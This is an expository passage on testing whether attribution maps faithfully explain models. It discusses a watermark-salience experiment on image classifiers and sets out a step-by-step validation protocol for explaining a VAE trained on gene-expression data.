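An explanation method can depend on the model's weights and still highlight whatever stands out in the input. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (February 2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained classifiers on three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. The classifiers trained with the informative watermark used it, since their score for separating cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label.

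The maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. Pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, regardless of how the classifier had been trained. Depending on the method and the training sets compared, the watermark's presence explained 42% to 72% of the variation in importance. Whether it had been informative or merely common in training explained at most 3%. An edge filter and the raw pixel values, which don't involve a model, gave similar patterns.

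They also reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values. The classifiers performed about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. These methods multiply by a pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, so the reversed result probably reflects the choice of zero as much as a bias towards bright objects.

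The finding is a serious warning for anyone who uses these maps to find out what a model learned, but it is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful. A classifier can react to a watermark that carries no information about the label, and classifiers trained without watermarks did somewhat worse when watermarks appeared. Some of the importance the maps assign to the watermark may therefore be correct. Clark and colleagues also tested only one type of network and discarded the signs of the scores, where Adebayo and colleagues found the clearest change.

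The test needs a different design for a VAE, because encoding any visible feature that varies is useful if it improves reconstruction. An analyst could add a watermark to a random half of the images and find a latent variable that tracks an object's position. If adding or removing the watermark leaves that variable unchanged, a faithful map for the variable should give the watermark no credit. Any credit the watermark gets is an error caused by salience. In single-cell data, highly active genes correspond to bright pixels, and a ranking of genes by activity replaces the edge filter.

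### A protocol for a VAE

An analyst can combine these tests into a protocol. Suppose the goal is to explain a VAE with ten latent variables, trained on the activity of 2,000 genes.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| State the target and baseline in advance | Choosing the question after seeing which scores look good |
| Plant known factors | A plausible explanation that is wrong |
| Check that the model learned them | Blaming the explanation for the model's failure |
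| Change to an equivalent latent space | A finding that depends on arbitrary axes |
| Retrain with several seeds | A finding that holds for only one training run |
| Change latents and predict the effect on samples | An account of the encoder that does not describe generation |
| Compare with random controls | A score that an uninformative explanation could also get |
| Repeat on new data | A method tuned to the original data |

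The statement of the target should be specific enough for someone else to compute the same scores. For example, the analyst could explain the encoder's mean for latent variable 3 and replace missing genes with values from 200 randomly chosen cells. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item reporting checklist, which its authors do not present as an agreed standard:

- the model and the number explained
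- what counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed
- the baseline
- the value function or the distribution of altered inputs
- the path or sampling scheme
- the mathematical properties that hold
- the size of the approximation error, with random seeds
- the result of a randomisation test
- a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- the known failures that could apply

The checklist is for predictive models. A report on a VAE should also state the prior, whether the target is a mean or a random draw, and any rotation or rescaling of the latent variables.

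The analyst can plant factors by altering real cells. A hidden variable P could strongly raise the activity of genes 1 to 40, and an independent variable Q could weakly raise that of genes 21 to 60. The 20 shared genes test whether the method can handle overlapping factors, and Q's weak effect tests whether it finds only conspicuous ones. Another 40 highly active genes, left unchanged, can serve as decoys. A random ranking would place on average 0.8 of P's 40 genes in its top 40, so finding 10 there would be far above chance, but it could still be unimpressive if ranking genes by their variance found 25.

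Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, offer a way to check what the VAE learned. They draw a code z from the prior, replace latent variable j with a new random value to get z′, decode both codes and encode the results again. If h denotes decoding followed by encoding, the response of variable k is

Mⱼₖ² = ½ E[(hₖ(z′) − hₖ(z))²]

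If Mⱼⱼ is close to 0, changing variable j has no effect that the encoder can detect, often because the VAE has stopped using the variable. If it is close to 1, the encoder recovers the new value almost exactly. A large response in a different variable suggests that the two are related, as when a VAE uses two variables to represent one angle. When the factors are known, Leeb and colleagues limit the new values to those that occur when only one factor changes, to show which factor each latent variable controls.

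They warn that a latent variable can correlate with a factor in the data without affecting that factor in generated samples, so correlation with P would not be enough. Their own measure detects changes through the encoder and would miss a change in a gene that the encoder ignores. When the factors are planted, the analyst can avoid this problem by measuring genes 1 to 40 directly in the decoded cells. If the VAE never learned Q, an explanation that omits Q's genes is not wrong, and the analyst can still use the later steps that compare the explanation with the model rather than with the simulator.

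An analyst can easily switch to an equivalent latent space by rotating the codes and undoing the rotation before decoding. If this changes the scores for a single latent variable, any claim about that variable should be limited to this network. A change in the label-free scores from Integrated Gradients would indicate a programming error.

Clark and colleagues used a reasonable design to follow for retraining. They combined five random initialisations with five splits of the data, giving 25 networks for each training set. In a VAE, variable 3 of one run may correspond to variable 7 of another with its sign reversed, so the analyst first has to match variables by their correlation across the same cells. If P's genes lead the ranking in 23 of 25 runs, the finding does not depend on one particular random seed. Training 25 copies is practical for a small VAE.

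The analyst should write down predictions about samples before decoding them. If the explanation lists genes 1 to 40 for latent variable 3, the analyst predicts that raising the variable by one standard deviation will raise the expression of those genes and leave the rest unchanged. The analyst then decodes several hundred pairs of codes and correlates the predicted changes with the actual ones. An encoder attribution can fail this test even if it is correct about the encoder.

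Some of the random controls should be hard to beat. Swapping explanations between latent variables shows whether each one is specific to its own variable. An untrained VAE and one trained on shuffled genes show how much of the result requires learning. The closest equivalent of the rewired networks is to replace P's genes with random sets that have similar activity and similar correlations with other genes. With 99 such sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

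New data should come from new donors, because cells from the same donor share biological and technical quirks. Tests of the planted factors should also use new sets of genes. The analyst should fix every choice before looking at the new data, as in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' study.

### User studies and laboratory experiments

An explanation can convince people without helping them predict the model. The participants in MExGen's survey, for instance, could judge only how plausible the highlighted text looked. Ross and colleagues instead designed a task that depends on the model's behaviour. Participants see a target sample and move sliders, one for each latent variable, until the decoder produces a close match. The researchers record how often and how quickly participants succeed.

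This task separated ordinary autoencoders from hand-built, disentangled models much more reliably than asking people to guess the value of one hidden variable, both in online experiments and in smaller studies where people thought aloud. It also works on real data with no known factors. But it measures how understandable a decoder is, and people can sometimes reach the target by trial and error. To test an explanation, researchers could give it to half the participants and see whether they need fewer moves than the other half. An explanation that helped would be useful for controlling the decoder, but it could still be wrong about why the encoder gave a cell its code. The task also requires samples that people can compare at a glance, so it doesn't suit lists of 2,000 gene activities.

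Laboratory experiments test a biological claim that depends on both the model and the explanation. If suppressing a high-ranking gene has no effect, the explanation may have misdescribed the model, or the model itself may be wrong about cells. A positive result is also ambiguous, because a biologist might have picked the same gene from its activity alone. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that lists of marker genes are incomplete and that full regulatory networks are generally unavailable for real perturbation data, so existing biological knowledge can only partly settle whether an explanation is correct.

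A better experiment would suppress both high-ranking and low-ranking genes, matched for activity, without telling the people who measure the outcome which are which. Suppose seven of ten high-ranking genes had an effect and two of ten low-ranking ones did. If the ranking were uninformative, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 3.5% of the time. This result would be reasonable evidence that the ranking contains biological information beyond gene activity. To test whether the explanation is also faithful to the model, the researchers would have to make the same changes in the model and check that its output changed as the explanation predicted.
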